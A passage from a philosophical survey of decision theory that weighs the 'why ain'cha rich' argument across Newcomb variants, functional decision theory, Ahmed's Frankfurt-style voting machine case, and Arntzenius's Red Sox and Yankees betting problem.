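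Nozick's original version fails the test because of a footnote, in which he specified that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. Someone who takes one box after a coin toss therefore does worse than someone who takes one box after thinking. Yudkowsky removes this condition by assuming that the predictor forecasts every kind of decision equally well.

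### A prediction or a trait?

A causalist can accept that the predictor pays for predicted one-boxing and still think the problem unfair. When the agent chooses, she can no more influence the prediction than her genes. The causalist may therefore say that the predictor has really paid for a trait, being the sort of person who takes one box. Joyce has a causalist called Rachel explain this to Irene, who refused the $1,000 and got the million. Rachel admits that she wishes she were Irene's type, by which she means that she would like to have had Irene's options. She still thinks Irene chose badly.

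Yudkowsky describes a stricter condition that would suit Rachel. A problem is *action-determined* if its mechanism refers only to acts the agent has already performed. Newcomb's problem isn't, because the predictor responds to what the agent will do later. Yudkowsky grants that it sounds fair to hold people accountable only for what they have done, and that no agent can systematically outperform a causalist on action-determined problems. But he objects that people do treat us according to what they expect us to do. For instance, a driver may rescue a stranded traveller only if he expects her to pay him once they reach town.

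Yudkowsky and Soares also try to show that a prediction is unlike a gene. They compare Newcomb's problem with a case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking is harmless. Suppose that a causalist can bind herself in advance, either to take one box or to give up smoking. She will bind herself to take one box if the predictor hasn't yet made its forecast, because doing so will cause the predictor to fill that box. But she won't bind herself to give up smoking, because that won't remove the lesion.

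This is a real difference between Newcomb's problem and Bluecomb, since nobody can turn her eyes blue by resolving to take one box. But it concerns what an agent could have done before the prediction, and causalists distinguish that from choosing afterwards. Yudkowsky anticipates this answer and thinks it shows what is wrong with CDT, since the agent receives the same amount whether she decides to take one box early or late.

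### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to get an agent the million without her having to bind herself, and to recommend smoking in the lesion case. Under FDT, an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, each will give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. An accurate predictor contains a model of the agent, and the two are related like the calculators. When a functional decision theorist imagines taking one box, she also imagines the model choosing one box and the predictor filling it. A lesion doesn't model anyone's decisions, so she treats her risk of cancer as the same whether or not she smokes, and she smokes.

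Yudkowsky and Soares say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. They also describe a case that causes trouble for their account of fairness. Suppose someone copies Fiona, an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, so everyone who performs the same act receives the same treatment. But Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unfair to her, and that one should compare her results with those of a causalist who must act differently from a copy of himself. They don't know how to construct such matching problems in general.

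The example shows that a payer can single out a theory without naming it, by punishing whatever its followers do. A causalist may suspect that Newcomb's predictor does this to her. The natural reply is that the cases differ, because a causalist could take one box if she decided to, whereas Fiona's copy will make whatever decision Fiona makes.

### Doing well across many problems

Greene excludes cases like the mind reader for much the same reason as Yudkowsky and Soares. He calls a test *theory-extensional* when its rewards can be specified without essential reference to the agent's decision theory. A demon who kills all causalists does not show that CDT gives bad advice, just as poisoning everyone who received a flu treatment would not show that the treatment is ineffective.

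He also thinks success in Newcomb's problem isn't enough to vindicate EDT, since evidentialists end up as poor as causalists when both boxes are transparent. He proposes judging theories by their average results in thought experiments that give the agent accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate. A good theory should at least recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. Greene's reasoning about the lesion is similar to the reasoning about the sodas. Following a theory that forbids smoking doesn't change who develops cancer, so its followers only miss out on the pleasure of smoking.

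Yudkowsky and Soares similarly appeal to other problems. They say that if a theory is known to do badly elsewhere, it can do well on a problem because that problem rewards irrationality. A rule of choosing alphabetically plainly does badly elsewhere. They think EDT does too, because of the lesion problem, but they consider it question-begging to dismiss a new theory this way.

Greene's approach leaves some difficult choices open. He wants to measure the effects of holding a theory, so his experiment starts when the agent could first adopt one. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, her theory cannot have influenced it, so Greene does not count the result as a test of the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need this restriction, because the two calculators agree regardless of which was built first. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem.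 Anyone ranking the theories overall would then have to decide how much each problem counts.

Caspar Oesterheld doubts that there is any neutral way to compare how well decision theories perform. In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT*, he writes that there is no agreed metric for judging whether one theory does better than another, even on a single problem. He thinks finding one may be as hard as settling on a decision theory.

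Yudkowsky describes an agent called Gloria, who works out the average payoff for each sort of choice and makes the choice with the highest average. No agent can systematically beat her on decision-determined problems, just as none can beat a causalist on action-determined ones. But Gloria's success follows from how he defined her and the problems, and he says that it doesn't yet show she is rational. Someone who prefers Gloria's results to the causalist's must still explain why decision-determined problems are the right test.

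*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog essay, goes further and denies that there is a well-defined fact about which theory is better. It compares the dispute to arguing about the best programming language. That conclusion seems hasty. Evidentialists, causalists and functional decision theorists can all agree that the mind reader's payments prove nothing about which theory is better, and that Dudley was foolish to buy a box he could have had for free. They lack a common standard only for problems on which their theories conflict.

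### Two people who look foolish

When people lack an agreed score, they often judge by who looks foolish. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) tests this with a short play. A visitor, Neutra, tours a laboratory with Professor Causey, a causalist who keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets and getting painful shocks. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it.

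| | Outlet predicted touching | Outlet predicted no touching |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |
| Don't touch | Slightly worse shock | Nothing |

Touching dominates, so Causey touches every outlet he passes. The scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody or received the worse shock. Children, most of the cats and the new students leave the outlets alone and are unharmed.

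Elga lists three replies for causalists. The first is that all the outcomes normally available to someone like Causey include a shock, so he is right to choose the milder one. The second grants that he would benefit from becoming a person who doesn't touch outlets, or from finding another job, but denies that his failure to do either counts against CDT. The third is that readers are confusing these devices with ordinary outlets. Elga notes that one could respond to the third reply by saying that touching an ordinary outlet is silly because people who touch it usually get shocked and people who don't touch it usually don't, and that the same is true of these devices.

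The following week, Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, who wants others to receive as few shocks as possible. Evidentia prepares to shock her with a stun gun. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would fire, and it gave Neutra 20 shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Evidentia doesn't know whether Neutra got those shocks. Neutra will almost certainly have had one shock in total if Evidentia fires and 20 if she doesn't. Neutra remembers last week and begs her not to fire, but Evidentia covers her ears.

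An evidentialist might reply that Evidentia could sense in herself whatever the device had detected, in which case EDT would imply that she shouldn't fire. Or the evidentialist might say that readers are judging Evidentia from the point of view of Neutra, who knows about last week, when they should be judging her by what she herself knows.

Neutra calls both professors irrational. They answer that their situations are the same apart from inessential details, and challenge her to name a decision rule that condemns them both. Elga agrees that the situations match. He thinks the details have misled our intuitions about at least one of them. For example, readers may quietly suspect that the outlets are ordinary and that the device on the ceiling is a smoke detector. He concludes that a defender of either theory should argue for her own answer and also explain why the opposite answer is tempting.

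Both cases are fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, since the devices respond only to predicted acts. People who leave the outlets alone get fewer shocks than Causey, and people whom Evidentia shocks get fewer in total than people she spares. Anyone who finds the first comparison decisive against Causey should also think that Evidentia is right to shock people, which few readers will accept easily.

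### Who gets to play

A prediction can also determine who faces a choice. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays her $1,000. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, and she can't stop the program herself once it is running. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and she is never wrong. She blackmails evidentialists and causalists, who would pay once blackmailed, but not functional decision theorists, who would refuse.

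FDT recommends refusing even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. If she wrongly threatens a refuser with probability 0.0009, refusers lose $900 on average, while payers lose $1,000. (If the probability were above 0.001, FDT would recommend paying.) So FDT can recommend that someone holding the letter lose $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares expect readers to resist this. Schwarz, who refereed their account for a journal and later published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the account is wrong.

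The same kind of selection can reverse the usual result in Newcomb's problem. Suppose there are 10,000 one-boxers and 10,000 two-boxers. A perfect predictor invites every two-boxer to play but only one in 2,000 one-boxers, and people who aren't invited get nothing.

| | Number who play | Winnings of each player | Average over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 5 | $1,000,000 | $500 |
| Two-boxers | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

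Someone who has an invitation faces the usual choice. One-boxing still guarantees that the million is there, and two-boxing still brings $1,000 more than one-boxing would have, so EDT and CDT give their usual advice. Yet two-boxers are now twice as rich on average as one-boxers, and they can ask the evidentialists why they aren't rich. The evidentialists can give the obvious answer that the predictor hardly ever let them play. This is a version of the opportunity defence, and it seems a good one.

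With a less reliable predictor, selection can change the choice too. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and invites everyone it expects to take both boxes, but only one in ten of those it expects to take one. Of 1,000 one-boxers, it invites 90 of the 900 it predicted correctly and all 100 of the others. Only 90 of these 190 players find the million, so they average about $474,000 instead of $900,000. Being invited is therefore evidence that the million is not in the box.

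The requirement that payoffs depend only on behaviour doesn't exclude either version, because the invitations, like the money, depend only on what the predictor expects people to do. With the perfect predictor, the reasoning that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to blackmail seems to favour taking both boxes, since being a two-boxer is worth $1,000 on average and being a one-boxer only $500. An evidentialist who has been invited will reply that she is already playing, so she should compare only people who face the choice. A causalist can then ask why she doesn't narrow the comparison further, to people who face the choice with the same amount in the box.

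## The voting machine: whether two-boxers lacked the chance of a million

A causalist who compares only players with the same amount in the opaque box assumes that someone who found it empty never had a chance of the million. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks this assumption with an argument from the debate over free will. He claims that if a bystander can deprive a voter of an opportunity merely by standing ready to interfere, the opportunity defence fails in at least one Newcomb problem. (He answers Wells's own two-stage case separately, in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*.)

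### Frankfurt cases

Many philosophers have thought that a person is responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample. Black wants Jones to do something and will make him do it if Jones is about to decide against it. But Jones decides by himself to do it, so Black never has to act. Frankfurt thinks Jones is responsible for what he did, although he could not have done anything else.

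In Frankfurt's version, Black waits until Jones makes up his mind. Critics replied that Jones could at least have chosen or tried to do otherwise, which might be enough for responsibility. So in later versions, Black can step in before Jones chooses. John Martin Fischer set his version during the 2008 US presidential election. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain, and if Jones shows any inclination to vote for John McCain, a computer will make him choose Barack Obama. Jones votes for Obama on his own, and the computer only monitors him.

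Ahmed needs to claim only that Jones could not have voted for McCain, not that Jones is responsible for his vote.

### From votes to money

In Ahmed's version, Jones votes by pressing a button marked "M" or one marked "O". He can choose M only if a certain pattern of brain activity, N*, has occurred in the preceding few seconds. N* can also occur before he chooses O, so it doesn't guarantee that he will choose M. The chip detects N* whenever it occurs.

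Suppose first that Black can override Jones's choice. If the chip detects N*, Black will make Jones choose Obama and vote for him. As it happens, N* never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama as he always meant to. Ahmed says that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, and he gives some reasons to believe this without trying to prove it. Talking someone out of a purchase, or raising the price a little, leaves him the opportunity to buy, but pointing a gun at him does not. Ahmed also borrows Daniel Dennett's idea that one person denies another an opportunity by arranging that the conditions it requires never hold together. To vote for McCain, Jones must have N* and not choose Obama, and Black has made sure that these two things never happen together.

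Now suppose the chip still reports N*, but Black can only watch. Jones then has the same opportunities he would have had without the chip, so he can vote for McCain, if anyone can ever do something they don't in fact do.

In the next case, Black controls the voting machine but not Jones's choice. If the chip detects N*, Black reprograms the machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones can press M, because Black does no more to stop him than when he could only watch. But Jones still can't vote for McCain. That would require both N* and a machine that works normally, and Black prevents this combination. Ahmed therefore reaches the same verdict as in the case where Black could override Jones's choice, since Black has only moved his interference from Jones's brain to the machine.

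In the last case, the machine pays $1,000 for pressing O and normally pays nothing for pressing M. Black wants everyone who presses M to get a million, so if the chip detects N*, he reprograms the machine to pay an extra $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this. He presses O, N* never occurs, and he leaves with $1,000.

| | Black detects N* | Black does not detect N* |
|---|---|---|
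| Press M | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Press O | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Ahmed argues that the new prizes don't change the structure of Jones's opportunities. Jones can press M, because Black still doesn't interfere with his choice. But he can't press M without getting the million. That would require N* and an unaltered machine, the same combination Black prevented when he was stopping votes for McCain.

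Pressing M corresponds to one-boxing and pressing O to two-boxing. O pays $1,000 more in either column, and Jones's choice cannot affect what the chip has already detected, so CDT recommends O. For EDT, the probability that Black detects N* is 1 given that Jones presses M. Let q be that probability given that he presses O.

V(M) = $1,000,000

V(O) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

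V(M) is greater when q × 1,000,000 is less than 999,000, that is, when q is below 0.999. EDT therefore recommends M as long as Jones thinks that Black detects N* in fewer than 99.9% of the people who press O. The condition is easy to meet because Black never misses anyone who presses M. If he detects N* in 10% of the people who press O, they average $101,000. If he detects it in 90% of them, they average $901,000, which is still $99,000 less than each person who presses M receives.

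### The step to the million

The rest of the argument is short:

1. Jones has an opportunity to press M.
2. Jones has no opportunity to press M without getting $1,000,000.
3. Therefore Jones has an opportunity to get $1,000,000.

If this is right, Jones can't excuse his $1,000 by saying that he never had the chance of more. He can press M, so at least one outcome open to him includes pressing M. No outcome open to him combines pressing M with missing the million, so in that outcome he gets the million.

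Ahmed also proves the step formally, in a weak modal logic (a logic of what is possible and what is unavoidable). He relies on the principle that if Jones can't bring about p without q, and can't avoid p, then he can't avoid q. A similar principle in the free will debate faces a well-known counterexample. Suppose nobody tossed a certain coin. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, and nobody had a choice about its not landing tails, but somebody had a choice about its landing neither way, because somebody could have tossed it. Ahmed replies that his principle concerns opportunities, and that anyone who could have tossed the coin had an opportunity to get heads, just as everyone who can enter a fair lottery has an opportunity to win.

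The conclusion is still conditional. If Black deprives Jones of the opportunity to vote for McCain, then Jones has an opportunity to get the million when the machine pays money. Someone who accepts the usual verdict on Frankfurt cases must therefore give up the opportunity defence in this case. A causalist may instead keep the defence and deny that Black deprives Jones of any opportunity. Ahmed leaves both options open.

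A causalist who rejects the verdict that Ahmed starts from would have company among philosophers of free will. Kadri Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, calls the literature on Frankfurt's stories a dead end, although she shares his view that free will is compatible with determinism. She is one of the new dispositionalists, who hold that Jones keeps the ability to do otherwise even when determinism is true and Black is standing by. Cohen (2016), in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, objects that this view conflicts with similar cases in which the person standing by would give an agent an ability instead of taking one away. So Ahmed's verdict is respectable, but a causalist who rejects it isn't inventing an excuse to save her decision theory.

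### Could Jones have pressed M?

The objection from determinism is that Jones had no opportunity to press M. N* had not occurred in his brain just before he pressed O, and without N* he could not choose M, so it seems he was no more able to press M than to get the million. Ahmed points out that his cases don't require that Jones's final action be determined, since the absence of N* rules out choosing M only for the next few seconds. But that may be enough for the objection, and Ahmed gives three answers to it.

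Dennett's most cautious answer is that only outside interference removes an opportunity. He thinks that people have a real opportunity when the outcome depends on their deliberation, even if their earlier brain state determines how they will deliberate. On this view, Jones can lose an opportunity because of Black, but not because of his own brain.

This answer seems to allow too much. Suppose that in a version of Bluecomb the observer is never wrong and, by a law of nature, only people with blue eyes ever choose one box. Nobody stops Green from taking one box, and anyone who takes one box finds the million. By Ahmed's reasoning, Green had an opportunity to get the million. Most people would say he had none, because his eyes are green. One could reply that Green was unable to take one box, but by the same reasoning Jones was unable to press M while N* was absent.

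Ahmed's next answer is that Green's eyes won't change colour, whereas Jones could have waited instead of pressing O, and nothing about his brain ruled out his pressing M later. This makes it more plausible that Jones had an opportunity to press M, but does less to show that he could have got the million. Ahmed accepts that N* *might* have occurred if Jones had waited, but not that it *would* have. A causalist can say that Jones might have received a better offer by waiting, but had no way to make Black offer it.

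Waiting also raises a separate objection. If delay makes N* more likely to occur at some point, CDT seems to recommend waiting, and the case is no longer a Newcomb problem. Ahmed replies that causalists would then either wait forever and get nothing, or eventually press O and get $1,000. But if waiting did make N* more likely, some of those who waited would leave with $1,001,000. His better reply is that waiting probably doesn't help. If N* occurs only in the seconds before a choice, delaying the choice doesn't make N* more likely to precede it. Similarly, if a space capsule opens its parachute only in the last minute before landing, delaying the descent doesn't make the parachute more likely to open.

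Ahmed's third answer to the determinist is more tentative. He drops the assumption that Jones can't choose M without N*, and supposes only that N* almost always precedes that choice. Nothing in the past then prevents Jones from pressing M. But there is a small chance that he will press M and get nothing, so Ahmed has to explain why that chance doesn't count as an opportunity. He compares two locked rooms. One has a steel padlock to which Jones has no key. The other has a combination lock with 100 million settings, and Jones doesn't know the right one. Jones could conceivably guess the combination, but for all practical purposes Black has locked him in.

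Ahmed holds that a lottery ticket gives Jones an opportunity to win, but a combination lock that he can try doesn't give him an opportunity to leave. His reason is that guessing the combination would be such a remarkable coincidence that it would suggest a conspiracy, whereas somebody's winning a big lottery does not. He adds that things would be different if Jones were one of millions of prisoners in the same position. It follows that Jones could gain an opportunity to leave his room because Black had locked up a great many other people, which is hard to believe.

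Even if one accepts the comparison, it covers only predictors that are almost never wrong about one-boxers. When the predictor is right 90% of the time, one one-boxer in ten gets nothing, and nobody could say that Black has made that result impossible for Jones. Yet EDT still recommends taking one box. An evidentialist might say that a 90% chance of a million is also an opportunity, but the causalist will answer that pressing M is only evidence of that chance, not a cause of it.

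Ahmed thinks an experiment could come close to his chancy case. In 2008, Soon and colleagues scanned people freely choosing between a left and a right button, and found brain activity that indicated the choice about seven seconds ahead. An experimenter could pay $1,000 for pressing the right button and nothing for the left, and add $1,000,000 whenever the earlier activity indicated the left. With current equipment, the analysis would finish only after the subject had chosen. The $1,000,000 would still depend only on the earlier brain activity, so the choice would not affect it.

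### Two kinds of opportunity

The remaining objection is that "opportunity" should mean what a causalist means by it, which Ahmed calls a C-opportunity. Jones has a C-opportunity to do something if he has an option such that, had he taken it, he would have done that thing. To work out what would have happened, one holds fixed everything his choice doesn't influence, including whether Black has detected N*. Since Black has detected nothing, Jones would have got $0 by pressing M, so he had no C-opportunity to get the million.

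Ahmed grants this, but points out that the same test changes the verdict in the voting case. Black has detected nothing there either, so if Jones had chosen McCain, Black would not have intervened and Jones would have voted for McCain. In a Frankfurt case, Black must therefore take away another kind of opportunity, which Ahmed calls an F-opportunity. One way to define it lets the past vary with the choice but holds fixed Black's plan and the link between N* and M. If Jones had pressed M, N* would have occurred first, and Black would have acted on it. Philosophers call such a conditional "backtracking", because it runs from a supposed choice back to its causes.

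| Does Jones have an opportunity to... | C-opportunity | F-opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| vote for McCain, when Black can override his choice? | Yes | No |
| vote for McCain, when Black can only watch? | Yes | Yes |
| press M, when the machine pays money? | Yes | Yes |
| press M and miss the million? | Yes | No |
| get the million? | No | Yes |

Ahmed's argument therefore doesn't depend on a change in the meaning of "opportunity". If the word means F-opportunity throughout, his premises are true and his conclusion follows. If it means C-opportunity throughout, Black never deprived Jones of anything in the voting case, so the conditional's "if" clause is false and Ahmed's claim is still true.

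But a causalist may use "opportunity" in both senses. She can say that Jones lacked an F-opportunity to vote for McCain and lacked a C-opportunity to get the million. Ahmed's conditional rules this out only if she must use the word in the same sense both times. Kaiserman, in *Alternative possibilities in context*, notes that the meaning of "could have acted otherwise" varies with context, although he argues that this doesn't save the principle that responsibility requires alternatives. The causalist isn't trying to save that principle. In the sense of "opportunity" she has specified, Jones had no opportunity to become a millionaire.

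She might even accept the backtracking conditionals. Fischer, whose voting case Ahmed adapts, holds that a two-boxer can grant that the prediction would have been different if she had taken one box, and still rely on dominance. In *Newcomb's Problem*, he asks what reasons the agent has in the possibilities that share the actual past. He thinks these reasons support taking two boxes if the predictor never makes a mistake, but one box if it *cannot* make one. That exception may matter here, since nobody in Ahmed's main version can press M without N*. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, thinks Fischer's attempt to combine backtracking with dominance fails.

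### Which kind excuses a two-boxer?

Ahmed recognises that the dispute now depends on whether lacking a C-opportunity to do better is enough to excuse someone, and he sketches an argument that it isn't. He adapts the voting case to make it more like Frankfurt's original story. Black now waits for Jones to decide, then forces him to vote for Obama if necessary. Jones has no C-opportunity to vote for McCain, because Black would step in if he decided to. Yet if Jones votes for Obama wholeheartedly, he is responsible for his vote. Perhaps a two-boxer is likewise responsible for being poor.

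Ahmed mentions one possible difference. In a standard Frankfurt case, Jones doesn't know that he lacks the alternative, whereas a two-boxer may know that she can't get the million. She won't know this if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, or if she hasn't yet decided what to do. A causalist can also agree that a two-boxer is responsible for taking both boxes but deny that she chose irrationally. Jones the voter got the result he wanted, so little follows from his case about someone who wanted a million and took the most she could get.

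Ahmed's other example comes from William MacAskill. If the predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box, that box will contain a wish that will save a million terminally ill children. The transparent box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed is inclined to take one box, and he thinks it reasonable to blame anyone who takes both for betting other people's lives on outwitting the predictor. If so, someone can deserve blame even though she had no C-opportunity to do better.

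Many readers will share his reaction, but the gum may explain much of it. Anyone even slightly unsure of CDT loses almost nothing by leaving the gum behind. If the transparent box instead contained a wish that would save a thousand other children, the prizes would be in the same proportion as in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer could then say that she had saved a thousand children whom a one-boxer would have left to die, and she would be much harder to blame.

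## Red Sox and Yankees: a bet with a forecast of winning or losing

A causalist would have less need to excuse her poverty in Newcomb's problem if she could point to another problem in which everyone has the same opportunities and evidentialists still end up poorer. In *No Regrets*, Frank Arntzenius (2008) offered a bet on baseball as such a problem. He finds both standard theories unsatisfactory and builds a new one from the idea that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. But he dismisses the argument from riches as an objection to CDT, and his bet seems to turn that argument against EDT.

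### The two bets

The Red Sox and the Yankees are about to play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of such games. Before each game, the agent must take exactly one of two bets. She can bet on the Yankees, risking $2 to win $1, or on the Red Sox, risking $1 to win $2.

| | Yankees win the game | Red Sox win the game |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

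If she knows nothing else, EDT and CDT both recommend the Yankees. Her bet has no influence on the game and gives her no evidence about it, so V and U are equal:

Yankees: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = +$0.70

Red Sox: 0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $2 = −$0.70

Before she bets, however, a perfect predictor of both her decisions and the games tells her whether she is going to win her bet. It doesn't tell her which team will win, but she can work that out from the announcement and her own choice. For example, if she hears that she will win and then bets on the Red Sox, the Red Sox must be about to win. Her evidential expected values after hearing that she will win are:

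V(Yankees) = 1 × $1 + 0 × (−$2) = $1

V(Red Sox) = 0 × (−$1) + 1 × $2 = $2

After hearing that she will lose, they are:

V(Yankees) = 0 × $1 + 1 × (−$2) = −$2

V(Red Sox) = 1 × (−$1) + 0 × $2 = −$1

EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox whatever she hears. The reason is easier to see when the columns show the result of the bet instead of the result of the game:

| | She wins her bet | She loses her bet |
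|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

In this table, betting on the Red Sox dominates. An evidentialist can accept the dominance argument, because after the announcement the agent is certain which column she is in, whichever bet she takes. But the bet helps to determine the column, so a causalist can't accept the argument. If the Yankees are going to win, the agent wins by backing them and loses by backing the Red Sox. This reverses Newcomb's problem, where the causalist accepts the dominance argument and the evidentialist rejects it.

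Chris Leong's forum post about this bet, *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds*, adds that the announcement only has to be true of the bet the agent actually makes. Suppose the predictor knows that the Yankees will win and that the agent will bet on them. It can truthfully tell her that she will win, even though she would have lost by betting on the Red Sox. Leong thinks this is a problem for both theories, because both assume that the announcement would be true whichever team she bet on. He is wrong about CDT, which holds the result of the game fixed and allows that a different bet would have made the announcement false.

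CDT's advice therefore depends on how confident the agent is, after hearing the announcement, that the Yankees will win. Arntzenius assumes that the announcement alone gives her no evidence about the game. She remains 90% confident that the Yankees will win, so U is still +$0.70 for betting on the Yankees and −$0.70 for betting on the Red Sox.

If all this is right, evidentialists always back the Red Sox and lose an average of 70 cents per game, while causalists always back the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents per game. The Yankees win equally often in the games each group bets on, so both groups face the same distribution of circumstances, as Wells requires. Ahmed accused causalists of ignoring "overwhelming empirical evidence" that their way of choosing does worse. Schwarz asks why the record of these bets wouldn't be equally overwhelming evidence against EDT.

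### What the agent knows when she bets

Ahmed and Price replied to Arntzenius in 2012. Wells accepts their reply, which he also credits to Ahmed's later book and to Hare and Hedden, even though he wants to refute EDT. He explains it by separating what the agent expects before the announcement (ex ante) from what she expects after it (ex post).

Before an evidentialist hears whether she will win or lose, she expects a bet on the Red Sox to lose 70 cents, and if she had to choose then, she would back the Yankees, like everyone else. EDT recommends the Red Sox only after she hears the forecast, when she expects them to be the better bet. If she has heard that she will win, she expects $2 from the Red Sox and $1 from the Yankees. If she has heard that she will lose, she expects to lose $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. So EDT never recommends a bet that she expects, at that time, to do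 worse than the other. Arntzenius's argument combines the average loss she expects before the forecast with the advice EDT gives after it.

The figures for 1,000 games show how this happens.

| | Games in which she hears "win" | Games in which she hears "lose" | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the Red Sox | 100 games, +$2 each | 900 games, −$1 each | −$0.70 |
| Always backs the Yankees | 900 games, +$1 each | 100 games, −$2 each | +$0.70 |

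Among people who hear the same forecast, those who back the Red Sox always do better by $1. They do worse overall because they hear a forecast of losing for 900 games, while those who back the Yankees hear it for only 100. This is Simpson's paradox again, but now the evidentialists do better within each group and worse overall.

The evidentialist's defence may sound suspiciously like the causalist's. She says it's unfair to compare her with people who mostly heard good news, much as two-boxers object to being compared with people who mostly had a full box. But the evidentialist sorts players by what they know. By the standard of Erica, the one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, someone who has heard that she will win faces a different choice from someone who has heard that she will lose. One-boxers and two-boxers have the same evidence, so Erica can still compare them.

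The reply gives a second condition on arguments from riches: one must judge a theory's advice and its results on the same information. If the theory gives its advice after an announcement, the relevant results are those of people who have heard it. This condition is independent of Wells's requirement of equal circumstances, since Newcomb's problem meets only the same-information condition and Arntzenius's bet meets only Wells's.

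Wells goes further and says that, from either standpoint, causalists are not richer on average. That seems too strong. If evidentialists backed the Red Sox in every game and causalists the Yankees, anyone could check their bank balances and see which group had more. On this reply, the gap remains but doesn't count against the advice EDT gives after each announcement. Schwarz thinks that judging the advice in this way already assumes EDT.

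An evidentialist should also be uncomfortable that she can foresee her own change of preference. Before the series, she hopes that she will back the Yankees, but she knows that she will want to back the Red Sox once she hears the predictor's forecast, whatever it is. Arntzenius's principle of Desire Reflection forbids such reversals. As he explains in a note to *No Regrets*, it rules out preferring now to receive a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning one will prefer an orange. The same-information condition can be used to defend each of the evidentialist's bets separately, but it doesn't explain why she should expect to change her mind.

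### Paying to silence the predictor

A causalist can build an argument from riches on this disagreement only if the evidentialist makes a costly choice ex ante, when she can foresee the cost. Wells tries to add such a choice by letting the agent pay a small fee, before the series begins, to silence the predictor for all of the games. The rest of the case is unchanged.

Eva, now a reflective evidentialist, knows that she will back the Red Sox in every game if she hears the announcements and the Yankees in every game if she doesn't. Not hearing them therefore raises her expected result by $1.40 per game, from −$0.70 to +$0.70. She would pay up to $140 to avoid the announcements over a series of 100 games.

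Eva can no longer appeal to the same-information condition, because she decides to pay on the same information that she uses to predict her winnings. If Casey, a reflective causalist, could refuse to pay and still count on backing the Yankees in every game, she would end up richer than Eva by exactly the fee. Both of them could see this in advance, so Arntzenius's argument would work after all.

But Casey can't count on it. Suppose that she refuses to pay and then hears that she will lose her next bet. Let p be her probability that the Yankees will win the game. Then, in dollars:

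U(Yankees) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

U(Red Sox) = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 3p

The Yankees are the better bet only if p, Casey's probability that they will win, is greater than 2/3. Since Casey knows that her bet will lose, she knows that the Yankees will win if and only if she backs the Red Sox. So p must equal her probability of backing the Red Sox.

| Casey's probability of backing the Red Sox | U(Yankees) | U(Red Sox) |
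|---|---|---|
| 100% | +$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| 90% | +$0.70 | −$0.70 |
| 66.7% | $0 | $0 |
| 0% | −$2.00 | +$2.00 |

CDT therefore recommends the Yankees only if Casey thinks she will probably back the Red Sox. But Casey is reflective, so if CDT recommended the Yankees, she would expect to follow its advice. She would then think she was unlikely to back the Red Sox, and CDT would not recommend the Yankees. Wells concludes that she cannot expect to back the Yankees every time.

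The 90% row contains the figures from the original argument. After bad news, an agent can remain 90% confident in the Yankees only if she is 90% confident that she is about to bet against them. Arntzenius avoids this result by assuming that the bettor doesn't know he is a causal decision theorist and has no degrees of belief about which bet he will take. This gives him the calculation he wants, but it doesn't help in the fee version, because someone who has no idea how she will bet can't predict that she will do well without paying.

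After bad news, Casey's preferences keep reversing, because whichever team she expects to back, the other looks better to her. Chloe's preferences reversed in the same way when she had to choose between the two doors. Wells compares this to Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, in which a man wants to avoid Death but believes that Death has correctly predicted which city he will be in.

Casey can't escape by always backing the Yankees after good news and the Red Sox after bad news. Suppose the Red Sox will win. If the predictor says she will win, she backs the Yankees and loses, and if it says she will lose, she backs the Red Sox and wins. Neither announcement would be true, so, as Leong points out, the predictor would have to keep quiet. This doesn't show that a 90% record and a perfect predictor are incompatible if people choose their bets freely, though one commenter on his post concludes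 that it does. The predictor can always make a true announcement to someone who backs the same team whatever she hears.

CDT doesn't always recommend the Yankees when Casey hears that she will win, either. The team she backs is then the one that will win, so if she is sure which team she will back, CDT recommends that team. Weatherson reports that causal theories disagree about choices with this structure and that Arntzenius's own theory agrees with EDT about them. Here, that would mean backing the Red Sox.

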